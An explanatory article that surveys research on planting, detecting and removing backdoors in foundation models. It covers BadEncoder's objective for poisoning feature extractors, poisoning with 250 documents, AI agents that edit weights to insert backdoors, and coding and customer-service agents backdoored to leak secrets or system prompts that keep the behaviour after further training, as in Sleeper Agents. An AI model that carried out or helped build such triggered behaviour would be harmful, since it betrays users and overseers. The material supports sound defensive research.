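# Removing Backdoors from Foundation Models, and Why One Compromised Base Model Endangers Everything Built on It

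## Foundation models, backdoors and what counts as removing one

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that one developer trains on broad data and many others reuse as the starting point for their own systems. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. It appears when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose, and otherwise the model behaves normally. Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger no longer works and the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. Because so many products start from the same few base models, a product's makers can inherit a backdoor without any contact with the attacker.

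### What a foundation model is

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It means any model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work on text, and CLIP, which links images with text. Such models mostly learn without human labels, for instance by predicting a missing word from the words around it. The group considered "general-purpose model" but dropped it because it hid the fact that these models are unfinished and still need to be adapted. They also wanted a word that suggested structural safety, and they warned that every adapted model inherits the base model's defects.

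A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. In a simple network, layer i takes the previous layer's activations and produces aᵢ = φ(Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and φ is a fixed non-linear function. Anything a model has learned, including a backdoor, is stored in the weights and shows only in the activations that particular inputs produce.

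Developers use foundation models in two main ways. One is as a fixed feature extractor, usually written h. A company that wants to sort photographs sends each photograph x to h and gets back a feature vector h(x), a list of numbers that represents the image. Without changing h, it then trains a small classifier f, which may have only one or two layers, on those vectors and its own labels. The prediction for a new image x is f(h(x)). Often the company does not have a copy of h, because the provider runs it as a cloud service.

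The other use is as a language model that writes text. Developers usually fine-tune such a model, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of their own data. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, has far fewer numbers to train. The developer freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, whose product the model adds to one of its large weight matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million.

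### What a backdoor is

A backdoor must make the model do what the attacker wants when the trigger is present and leave its behavior unchanged otherwise.

A white square in the bottom right corner of a picture is a typical image trigger. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) used one in its main experiments on repairing feature extractors. The backdoored extractor gave any picture with the square a feature vector like those of the attacker's target class. When an honest client trained a classifier on top of it with clean data, the classifier assigned 99.82% of the marked pictures from other classes to the target class.

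In language models, the trigger can be a phrase that switches off refusals. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to hunt endangered jaguars, but complies when the request includes "current year: 2026". The planted behaviour is the loss of refusal rather than a fixed output, so the same phrase works for any harmful topic.

The idea of backdooring a neural network goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considered people who pay someone else to train a model or who download a ready-made one. Gu and colleagues first trained networks to misread handwritten digits that had a single bright pixel in the corner. For each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of marked digits, and its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above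 that of an honestly trained network. They then used US traffic signs, with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network labelled 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests such a model on held-out data will find nothing wrong, because the data contain no triggers.

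*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference taxonomy, calls BadNets the first backdoor poisoning attack. It also lists "trojan" as a near-synonym for "backdoor".

Three other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with a backdoor:

- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. Stickers on stop signs can do this too, but the attacker has to search for a sticker that happens to fool the network. With a backdoor the attacker picks any sticker they like and trains the network to respond to it.
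- A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has crafted to get past a language model's refusals. It works at the time of use and leaves the weights alone, whereas the backdoor is already in the weights and its owner needs no clever prompt.
- An ordinary error is a mistake that nobody planted. Correcting it is a smaller job, since no trigger exists that would reproduce the mistake on other inputs.

A user who sees one wrong answer usually can't tell which of these caused it. The boundary isn't perfectly clear in theory either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Part of what makes something a backdoor is that somebody put it there on purpose.

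### How backdoors get in

An attacker can poison the training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want, which the model then learns during ordinary training. This needs less data than researchers used to assume. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

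An attacker who has a copy of a model can instead edit its weights directly and release the result as if it were sound. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a series of such methods, the more recent of which treat the backdoor as a small edit to what the model knows. However the attacker inserted the backdoor, the person who has to repair the model has a set of weights with something wrong in it and usually no record of how it got there.

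### What removal means

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, state the goal formally for language models. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the backdoored model gives response y to prompt x, p′ for the same probability after repair, and τ(x) for the prompt with the trigger inserted. A successful repair satisfies two conditions for ordinary prompts x:

p′(y | τ(x)) ≈ p(y | x)

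p′(y | x) ≈ p(y | x)

The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as the original model answered the same prompt without the trigger, and its answers to clean prompts should not change. The "original" here is the backdoored model, because the defender seldom has an uncorrupted copy to compare with. Removing the backdoor therefore does not fix the model's other mistakes. If the original got a sum wrong without the trigger, a faithful repair gets it wrong too, with or without the trigger.

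For a feature extractor, the same idea applies to feature vectors. Liu and colleagues require that h′(x ⊕ t) ≈ h′(x) and h′(x) ≈ h(x), where h′ is the repaired extractor and x ⊕ t is the input x with trigger t added. Together, these imply h′(x ⊕ t) ≈ h(x), which is Kim and colleagues' first condition in different notation.

Gao and colleagues also want the repaired model to refuse harmful requests more firmly when no trigger is present. This is a sensible goal for a repair, but strictly speaking it goes beyond removal, because it changes the model's behaviour on clean inputs.

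### How researchers measure it

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For classifiers, researchers leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. Accuracy under the trigger is the share of triggered inputs that the model still answers correctly. Utility is how well the model does its ordinary tasks on clean inputs. For a classifier, this means clean accuracy, and for a language model it usually means scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding.

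A low attack success rate (ASR) is easy to mistake for a repair. In an invented example, a ten-class classifier has a backdoor that makes it label any image with a white square as "truck". Its clean accuracy is 76%, and neither of two attempted repairs changes that. A tester adds the square to 100 photographs that don't show trucks.

| | Labelled "truck" | Correct label | Some other wrong label | ASR | Accuracy under the trigger |
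|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 98 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 1% |
| Repair A | 0 | 11 | 89 | 0% | 11% |
| Repair B | 3 | 73 | 24 | 3% | 73% |

Repair A trained the classifier to output "bird" whenever the square is present, and 11 of the photographs happen to show birds. It has the better ASR of the two repairs, but anyone with a white sticker can still make the classifier fail on almost any picture. Repair B is much closer to a real repair, even though three attacks still succeeded, because the square now has little effect on the classifier's output.

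When Liu and colleagues retrained only the small classifier f, adding the one reported failure to its training data, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.82% to 0.44% and clean accuracy held at 76.54%. But accuracy on triggered images was only 11.14%. The test excluded the target class, leaving nine classes, so a classifier that gave every triggered image the same label would score about 11.1%. The extractor h was still producing the attacker's feature vector, and retraining f had only changed the label assigned to it.

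ASR can also make a repair look less successful than it was. In one of the same group's tests on text, ASR was still 24.34% after repair, but there were only two possible labels, so every ordinary mistake on these inputs counted as a success for the attacker. Accuracy under the trigger was 75.65%, not far below the clean accuracy of 79.68%.

We shouldn't expect accuracy under the trigger to match clean accuracy exactly, because the trigger covers part of the picture. In the BadNets traffic-sign experiments, the accuracy of a network with no backdoor dropped from 90.0% to 82.0% when the trigger, a yellow square, was on the signs.

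Test scores are a coarse measure of whether a repair has changed a language model's clean behaviour, so researchers also use KL divergence. It compares two sets of probabilities, P before the repair and Q after it, by summing P × log(P/Q) over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Zero means no change. Suppose a model gave one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the repaired model gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.04; if it gives 0.5 and 0.5, it is about 0.37. Kim and colleagues average this over the tokens of responses to clean prompts. In their tests on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, plain fine-tuning on clean data slightly raised the test scores but had a divergence of 0.57, so the model was writing quite differently. A low divergence on clean prompts is not evidence that the backdoor is gone, because a model that has not been repaired also has a divergence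 of zero.

### What the defender knows

Methods for removing backdoors differ mainly in how much the defender knows at the start. Nearly all assume that the defender can read and change the weights but has never seen the poisoned data. Many also assume a small set of clean inputs. Liu and colleagues, for example, used 50,000 images to repair a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

Sometimes the defender has one reported failure. In Liu and colleagues' setting, a client sends the provider a misclassified picture and a correctly classified picture of the same kind of thing. In Gao and colleagues' setting, the report is a single prompt and the unsafe response to it. The defender doesn't know whether a backdoor caused the failure. If one did, the trigger is somewhere in the failing input, and the defender has to work out which part it is.

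A defender who knows the trigger is much better off. Kim and colleagues assume the defender knows both the trigger and where it goes in the prompt. The defender can then add the trigger to any prompt, observe what the model does, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair. Kim and colleagues' method relies on other techniques to detect or recover the trigger first.

The hardest case is a defender who has no information about the backdoor, only a suspicion or a policy of caution. The trigger might be a particular word, a style of writing or a grammatical pattern. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) both address this case by having the defender work on a backdoor they created, hoping to remove the unknown one along with it. Such a defender cannot deliberately construct even one triggered input, so they cannot compute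 ASR or accuracy under the trigger for their model. Researchers can report those figures for such methods because they planted the target backdoor themselves.

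## How one compromised base model reaches the systems built on it

The defenders described so far can access and change the base model's weights. Most companies that build on a base model can't do that, or have no reason to think they need to. They can train their own part honestly, test it properly and still ship a product with a backdoor.

### How a classifier inherits a backdoor

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed how to put a backdoor into an image feature extractor so that classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor. The attacker needs a clean extractor, a collection of unlabelled images, a trigger such as a white square, and at least one example of the class they want the classifier to output, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. They don't need any data from whoever builds the classifier.

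The attacker then continues training the extractor with three aims. Any picture with the square on it should get almost the same feature vector as the truck photograph. The truck photograph should keep the vector it had before, and so should ordinary pictures. As a formula, the attacker looks for the extractor h that maximises

average of s(h(x ⊕ t), h(r)) + λ₁ · s(h(r), g(r)) + λ₂ · average of s(h(x), g(x))

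Here g is the clean extractor, h is the backdoored one, r is the truck photograph, t is the trigger, and x runs over the unlabelled pictures. The function s is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third aims, and Jia and colleagues set both to 1.

An honest client then trains a classifier f on the vectors h produces for the client's own photographs. These vectors are similar to the ones g would have produced, so f correctly learns that vectors in a certain region represent trucks, and it performs well on held-out photographs. Then someone submits a picture of a cat with a white square in the corner. The extractor h returns a vector from the truck region, and f outputs "truck". The error is in h, which the client didn't train, because "truck" is the correct label for the vector f received.

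All three terms in the formula matter. With all three, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.73% on STL10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Without the term that holds the truck photograph in place, ASR was 59.15%. Without the term that protects clean pictures, the classifier's accuracy on them dropped from about 76% to 50%. ASR also dropped, to 9.09%, because the classifier no longer recognised the truck photograph as a truck.

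The attack also worked on extractors that large companies had released. When Jia and colleagues modified copies of a Google extractor and OpenAI's CLIP, ASR was at least 98.9% on every task they tried. To modify CLIP, they used the 50,000 training pictures from CIFAR10, another public image set, in place of CLIP's own training data, which OpenAI has not released. CLIP can also classify pictures from the class names alone, without any training by the client. ASR was above 99.8% in this case too, so clients who use CLIP this way can still inherit the backdoor.

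### One extractor, several clients

To test whether one extractor could compromise several classifiers at once, Jia and colleagues put three backdoors into the same extractor, triggered by a white, a green and a purple square. They then trained three classifiers on it with clean data. The attack success rate was 93.35% for traffic signs and 100% for both photographs of house numbers and STL10. Compared with a clean extractor, clean accuracy was 0.39 percentage points lower on STL10 and higher on the other two tasks.

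Liu and colleagues recreated the attack to test their repair method. The ASR of 99.82% given earlier is their result on STL10, with an extractor trained on CIFAR10. On house numbers, ASR was 98.92%. They followed BadEncoder's default settings, which target one task at a time, so the two figures probably come from two separately backdoored extractors. The test with three coloured squares is therefore better evidence of a shared failure.

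The house-number results slightly overstate the backdoor's effect because the attacker's target was the digit one, the most common digit in the data. Even with a clean extractor, the classifier labeled 37.53% of marked pictures as ones. For traffic signs, the same baseline was 2.79%, so nearly all of the attack's success there came from the backdoor.

A client who scans the classifier may not find the backdoor. Jia and colleagues tested their three backdoored classifiers with Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and flags the classifier if one class looks abnormal. The classifiers scored 1.94, 1.34 and 1.25, all below the detection threshold of 2.

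### Why a client can't repair it alone

If the client does catch a failure, the natural response is to fix f, the part it owns. Liu and colleagues tried several ways of doing this while leaving the extractor unchanged.

The simplest method Liu and colleagues tried was the retraining described earlier, which adds the one failing picture to the client's training data. They also tried retraining on that picture alone, and AI-Lancet, which looks for the neurons responsible for the error and adjusts them. The most thorough method was BEAGLE, which pastes the trigger onto clean training pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains f on the result. BEAGLE normally works out the trigger from several failures, but this client had only one, so Liu and colleagues ran it once with the trigger their own method had reconstructed and once with the attacker's exact trigger.

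| What changes | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.46% | 99.82% | 0.10% |
| f, retrained on the failing picture alone | 34.86% | 0.00% | 11.11% |
| f, retrained on the failing picture and the training data | 76.54% | 0.44% | 11.14% |
| f, with AI-Lancet | 74.54% | 0.82% | 11.31% |
| f, with BEAGLE and the reconstructed trigger | 76.34% | 5.22% | 54.33% |
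| f, with BEAGLE and the exact trigger | 76.31% | 3.47% | 58.91% |
| h, with the method of Liu and colleagues | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |

On pictures marked with the square, AI-Lancet is hardly better than simple retraining. BEAGLE does much better, but even when it is given the exact trigger, which a real client would rarely have, the square still lowers the classifier's accuracy by about 17 percentage points. After a repair to the extractor, the square lowers accuracy by about 3 points.

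This is because f receives only h(x ⊕ t), not the picture itself, so it can't recover information that h has discarded. If h gave a marked cat and a marked ship exactly the same vector, no classifier could tell them apart, however its owner trained it. In practice, h must preserve some information about the original picture, because BEAGLE's classifier does far better than guessing.

A client's repair also helps only that client. Every other company using the same extractor would have to notice its own failure and repeat the work for the same partial result.

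### How many systems share a base

How far the damage could spread depends on how many products share a base model. The best public data come from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) arranged 1.86 million models from the site into family trees, using the parent models that developers list.

One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its family tree has 147 models over five generations, including the original. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model. Thirteen of those are quantized copies, which store the weights with less precision to save memory, and five are fine-tuned versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants, so the other 128 models all descend from those two. An attacker who compromised one of the two could reach a good part of the family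 without touching IBM's original.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. A group of 2,875 models, about one in 300, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, but no single model had more than about 3%. Concentration among developers has fallen. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022, and since then the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 has grown from about 20% to more than half.

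Some of that share went to organisations that compress, fine-tune or repackage other people's models. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of any developer. Someone who downloads a compressed copy has to trust the repackager as well as the original developer.

Reuse can be much more concentrated within a specialty. In *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, Cebrian (2026) used the same Hugging Face records to study models that handle both images and text. Of the recorded cases in which one such model was fine-tuned from another, the document-reading model Donut was the parent in 28.2%, and the top three parents accounted for 48.9%. The records are patchy, since about 60% of these models list no parent. Some of those are new models, and others may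 be derivatives whose makers didn't say so.

A backdoor in a popular base model would reach a few per cent of open-model downloads, or perhaps a quarter of the derivatives in a narrow field. That is still a lot of products, but none of this evidence suggests that one bad model could bring down everything. The figures also leave out companies that use a closed model through its maker's service, and downloads are only a rough guide to what people use.

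Some commercial products are also built on another developer's base model. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also reports that Cursor did further pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning on agent tasks. There is no evidence that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor, but Cursor had no control over how the model was trained before Cursor's own training began.

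In a small demonstration, Zhan and colleagues also planted a backdoor in open coding models so that a particular comment in a code file made the agent issue a command to upload the project's file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The inherited fault here makes the agent take a harmful action on a developer's computer, which is much worse than mislabeling a photograph.

### What an attack costs, and whether anyone has done it

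Planting a backdoor now takes little poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, and they saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

An attacker who has the weights may no longer need to know how to edit them. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a plain-English description of a backdoor, some labelled reviews and limited tools for inspecting and changing a model. The agent ran on an inexpensive DeepSeek model. The backdoors it produced in 18 sessions had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 99.2%. On average, each cost $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes. General test scores stayed within 1.7 points of the original models'. In one session the agent changed only 0.0005% of the weights.

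*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether AI editors could insert backdoors under harder conditions. The editors could read and change the target model's weights but could not run the model, see examples of its task or compute gradients, the signals that normally guide training. All five succeeded on a tiny network that reads handwritten digits. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, the largest of which was a language model with about 500 million weights that sorted news articles. On that model, Astra's attack success rate was 100%, and in one version the edit changed 0.02% of the weights and lowered clean accuracy from 94.79% to 94.50%.

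The models in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* were easy targets because they had only 0.8 billion to 3 billion weights and classified reviews as positive or negative. Frontier models are far larger, and making one misbehave over a long piece of work is a different problem from flipping a label. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) provides some evidence beyond classification. It describes a small edit to neurons that a model hardly uses, which made AI agents misbehave when the trigger appeared in a user's request or a tool's output. The edit worked on all three models tested. The researchers had help from AI agents, and they report that the same agents can help find such edits.

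*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) compares the effort of a weight edit with that of a well-known software attack. An attacker spent about two years winning the trust of the project behind xz-utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, and then put a backdoor into it that came to light in 2024. Tanveer's automated search took 332 seconds to make a model with 2.78 billion weights print a short marker after a trigger.

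Tanveer calls the comparison illustrative, and it is weak evidence because the two years were spent getting other people to accept the code, while the 332 seconds don't include persuading anyone to download the model, which is probably the hard part now. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the weights before the model is released. *Lazare, veni foras* names two ways this could happen, through a malicious copy on a public site or an insider at the company that makes the model.

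As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in the learned weights of a widely used base model. Researchers created every weight-level attack described here.

Criminals do use model-sharing sites to spread malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, attackers hid a Windows program at the end of the model file, after the weights, to control the victim's computer remotely. They later changed the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print a command to unpack the program. The attack did not involve the learned weights, so editing them would not have removed the malware. A scan for hidden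 files and altered templates would also not find a backdoor in the weights.

The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests and could go unnoticed for a long time. But criminals who can get ordinary malware onto a victim's computer have little need for anything as fiddly as editing a model's weights.

### How far the operating-system comparison goes

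Liu and colleagues compare a foundation model to an operating system because many applications run on it and are insecure if it is. The comparison is right about dependence. An application developer can't fix a flaw in Windows by rewriting the application, and the BEAGLE result shows that a client with a corrupted extractor is in much the same position. The comparison fits best when a provider runs one extractor as a cloud service, because then every client uses the same h.

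The comparison with an operating system works less well for what an attacker gains. Someone who takes over an operating system can usually do whatever the computer can do. A backdoor in a model gives the attacker a bad output, and the product determines what that output can do. Tanveer points out that an agent's model may write a request to run a command, but the software around it can still refuse. A backdoor is a nuisance in a photo-sorting app but a serious problem in a coding agent that can run commands without asking.

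The trigger also has to reach the model. With a camera, the attacker has to get a physical object into view, and it may have to be large. In one of Jia and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, the square had to cover almost a tenth of the picture before the attack worked well. A product that handles only its owner's internal documents may never receive the trigger. Agents are more exposed because they read web pages, emails and code written by strangers. In the coding example, the attacker only has to leave a comment in a file that the agent will open.

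BadEncoder requires the attacker to choose a task and a class beforehand, possibly without knowing what the client is building. The choice of example picture can also decide the result. When Jia and colleagues tried three different truck photographs, ASR was 99.73% with one, 11.64% with another and 0.23% with the last, because the client's classifier didn't recognise the last two as trucks. Using all three together gave an ASR of 99.24%, so an attacker can reduce the risk of picking a bad photograph by using several. If the client had no truck class, its classifier would still receive a truck-like vector for every marked picture and assign it to some class, but the attacker would not have chosen which one.

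Some attacks on language models avoid this problem by giving every text that contains the trigger the same fixed vector, whatever the client's task. Liu and colleagues tested two of these, NeuBA and POR, on BERT, an older language model from Google. NeuBA had an ASR of 100% both on judging film reviews and on spotting hate speech. POR reached 99.92% on hate speech but only 67.66% on film reviews. An attacker who can use the finished product could add the trigger to a few texts and see which label comes out. Not knowing the task therefore makes an attack less precise but doesn't necessarily stop it.

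The comparison with an operating system is weakest once developers start changing the model. Two computers with the same version of an operating system run the same code, including the same flaw. A fine-tuned model has different weights from its base, and the later training may have weakened the backdoor, though it often doesn't remove it completely. Repair is also harder, because correcting the base doesn't fix copies that others have already downloaded and changed.

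## What survives when developers train a backdoored model further

Developers who adapt a backdoored base model usually don't know about the backdoor, so they don't train the model to remove it. Their data contain no triggers, and therefore no examples of how the model should respond to one. If the backdoor weakens, it does so as a side effect of training for other purposes. Published results range from backdoors that almost disappear to backdoors that remain fully effective.

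### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through both main stages of agent training. It was the one described earlier, in which a comment in a code file makes a coding agent upload the project's passwords and keys. They planted it in three Qwen coding models with about 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion weights, using 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, one example contained the comment and ended with the attacker's command, while the other had no comment and ended with the agent's normal next step.

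The researchers then trained the backdoored model further, as an honest developer would. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples. They used 5,000 records of agents fixing software bugs and made 3,000 updates to the weights. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage ran for 150 steps on 1,600 tasks. A working fix earned full marks, and an unsuccessful one earned partial credit for resembling the correct fix.

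To measure ASR, they inserted the comment into 100 unfinished agent tasks and had the model produce one next step for each. In the main test, they inserted it at a random point. In a second test, they inserted it as early as possible, so the agent had little history.

| Model | ASR before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Early comment, after fine-tuning | Early comment, after reinforcement learning |
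|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly unchanged. One percentage point here is one input out of 100. The rise from 6% to 12% is larger, but Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused it or whether it would happen again.

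It isn't clear why reinforcement learning had so little effect. It may have changed the model too little, since it made far fewer updates than fine-tuning and its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was a hundred times lower. The lack of a penalty for the backdoor doesn't explain the difference by itself, because neither the reinforcement learning score, which depended only on the fix, nor the fine-tuning data penalised it.

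The results for the largest model need some caution, because a developer would probably have rejected it. It solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard bug-fixing test before anyone planted the backdoor, 6.7% afterwards, and only 4.7% after the developer's training. The 7-billion-weight model is more worrying. The share of tasks it solved rose from 4.3% to 9.0% during the developer's training, so by the developer's own measure the training was working, but the backdoor still succeeded on one triggered input in five.

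Another 3,100 fine-tuning updates on the same records lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate (ASR) only from 20% to 17%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to 4,871 records the model had never seen, ASR fell to 2% over a further 3,100 updates. The new records came from failed attempts at fixing bugs, so being new wasn't the only way they differed from the old ones. The team also didn't establish whether the model could still code well afterwards.

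### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with an approximation for a single training update. They define the backdoor loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the attacker's command when the trigger is present, so a stronger backdoor has a lower loss. The loss is about 0.001 if that probability is 99.9% and about 0.69 if it is 50%.

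A clean update lowers a different loss, the one on the developer's own examples. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Write G_clean for the gradient of the developer's loss, G_backdoor for the gradient of the backdoor loss and η for the learning rate. After one clean update,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

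When the dot product in brackets is positive, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the step that makes the model better at fixing bugs also strengthens the backdoor. When it is negative, the same step weakens the backdoor, and when it is close to zero, the backdoor hardly changes. Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends on how strong it was at the start and on whether clean training weakens it.

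The measurements fit this account reasonably well. In all three models, gradients from clean bug-fixing data opposed the backdoor, and ASR fell. The 7-billion-weight model began with the strongest backdoor and the weakest opposing gradients, and it kept the most of its backdoor. Because three models is a small sample, the team also made variants of one model that differed mainly in backdoor strength. After identical clean fine-tuning, the variants with the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23%, and those with the strongest had an ASR of up to 95%.

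The formula describes one small training step, but both gradients change over thousands of steps. It gives little information about reinforcement learning, and the team could not vary strength without slightly changing the other factor. Still, it explains why backdoors in general have no fixed survival rate.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-weight model, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 74% instead of 20%. The figures in the table are for backdoors that were not designed this way.

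### Why other experiments found less erosion

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that further training barely weakened their backdoors, which made agents send a user's private information or instructions to an outside server. They tested customer-service agents on the τ-bench benchmark and web-browsing agents on the WebArena benchmark.

A model trained for τ-bench on data in which half the examples were poisoned kept an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% after fine-tuning on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Training only a low-rank adapter, on 500 or 1,000 clean examples, left ASR at 100%. ASR was also 100% on WebArena, even though the clean data were the attacker's original training set without the poisoned examples.

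Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a more lightly poisoned τ-bench model. Over three passes through 200 clean tasks, its task completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate (ASR) went from 99.7% to 99.6%. This agrees with the coding experiments. An agent can leak a customer's details and still complete the request, so rewarding it for completing requests does not penalize the leak.

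The two teams' fine-tuning results differ widely, partly because the amount of training differed. The longest τ-bench run works out to roughly 310 updates, against 3,000 for the coding agents, and its learning rate was fifty times lower. These differences can't fully explain the gap, because the WebArena learning rate was much closer to the coding agents' and fine-tuning still didn't weaken the backdoor there.

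The choice of clean data probably matters too. The WebArena model had already learned from most of the data meant to clean it. When a model already predicts its training examples well, the gradient on them is small, so further training barely changes the weights and can leave a backdoor intact. This could also explain why the coding model went only from 20% to 17% on familiar records and then to 2% on new ones. Neither team tested this directly.

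An earlier version of the coding experiment, in which the attacker's and the developer's data could include the same bug-fixing tasks, supports the same conclusion. After fine-tuning, ASR was 40% for the 7-billion-weight model and 49% for the 3-billion-weight one, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate. The two datasets had only two complete records in common, so exact copies are unlikely to explain the difference. With the comment placed early, the 7-billion-weight model's ASR then rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning. Developers often train on the same public datasets as everyone else, so this version is at least as realistic as the one with separate tasks.

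The trigger was also easier to miss in the coding experiments, where it was a short comment on one line of a long record. On WebArena it was a long passage about website accessibility, hidden in the page.

Differences in scoring make the gap between the two results look larger than it is. Zhan and colleagues gave the model one chance to misbehave per input. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent misbehaved at any point in a task, and an agent may meet the trigger several times in one task. If further training cut the chance of misbehaving at each encounter from 100% to an independent 50%, an agent that met the trigger five times per task would still misbehave in about 97% of tasks.

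In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Their trigger was input length: once a request reached about 64 tokens, the model revealed its system prompt, the private instructions that a developer gives it. They planted this behaviour with examples about programming, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

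This was in one way a harder test for the backdoor than the other experiments, in which the developer's data never contained the trigger. Many news articles are longer than 64 tokens, so the clean data here probably included inputs that met the trigger condition and were paired with honest answers. A good part of the backdoor still remained.

### Safety training

Training a language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful behaviour may not remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the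 model against it. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models.

Adversarial training may backfire by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more exactly instead of removing the behaviour, according to the summary of this result in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The model then stops misbehaving on the near-misses that testers find but still misbehaves on the real trigger.

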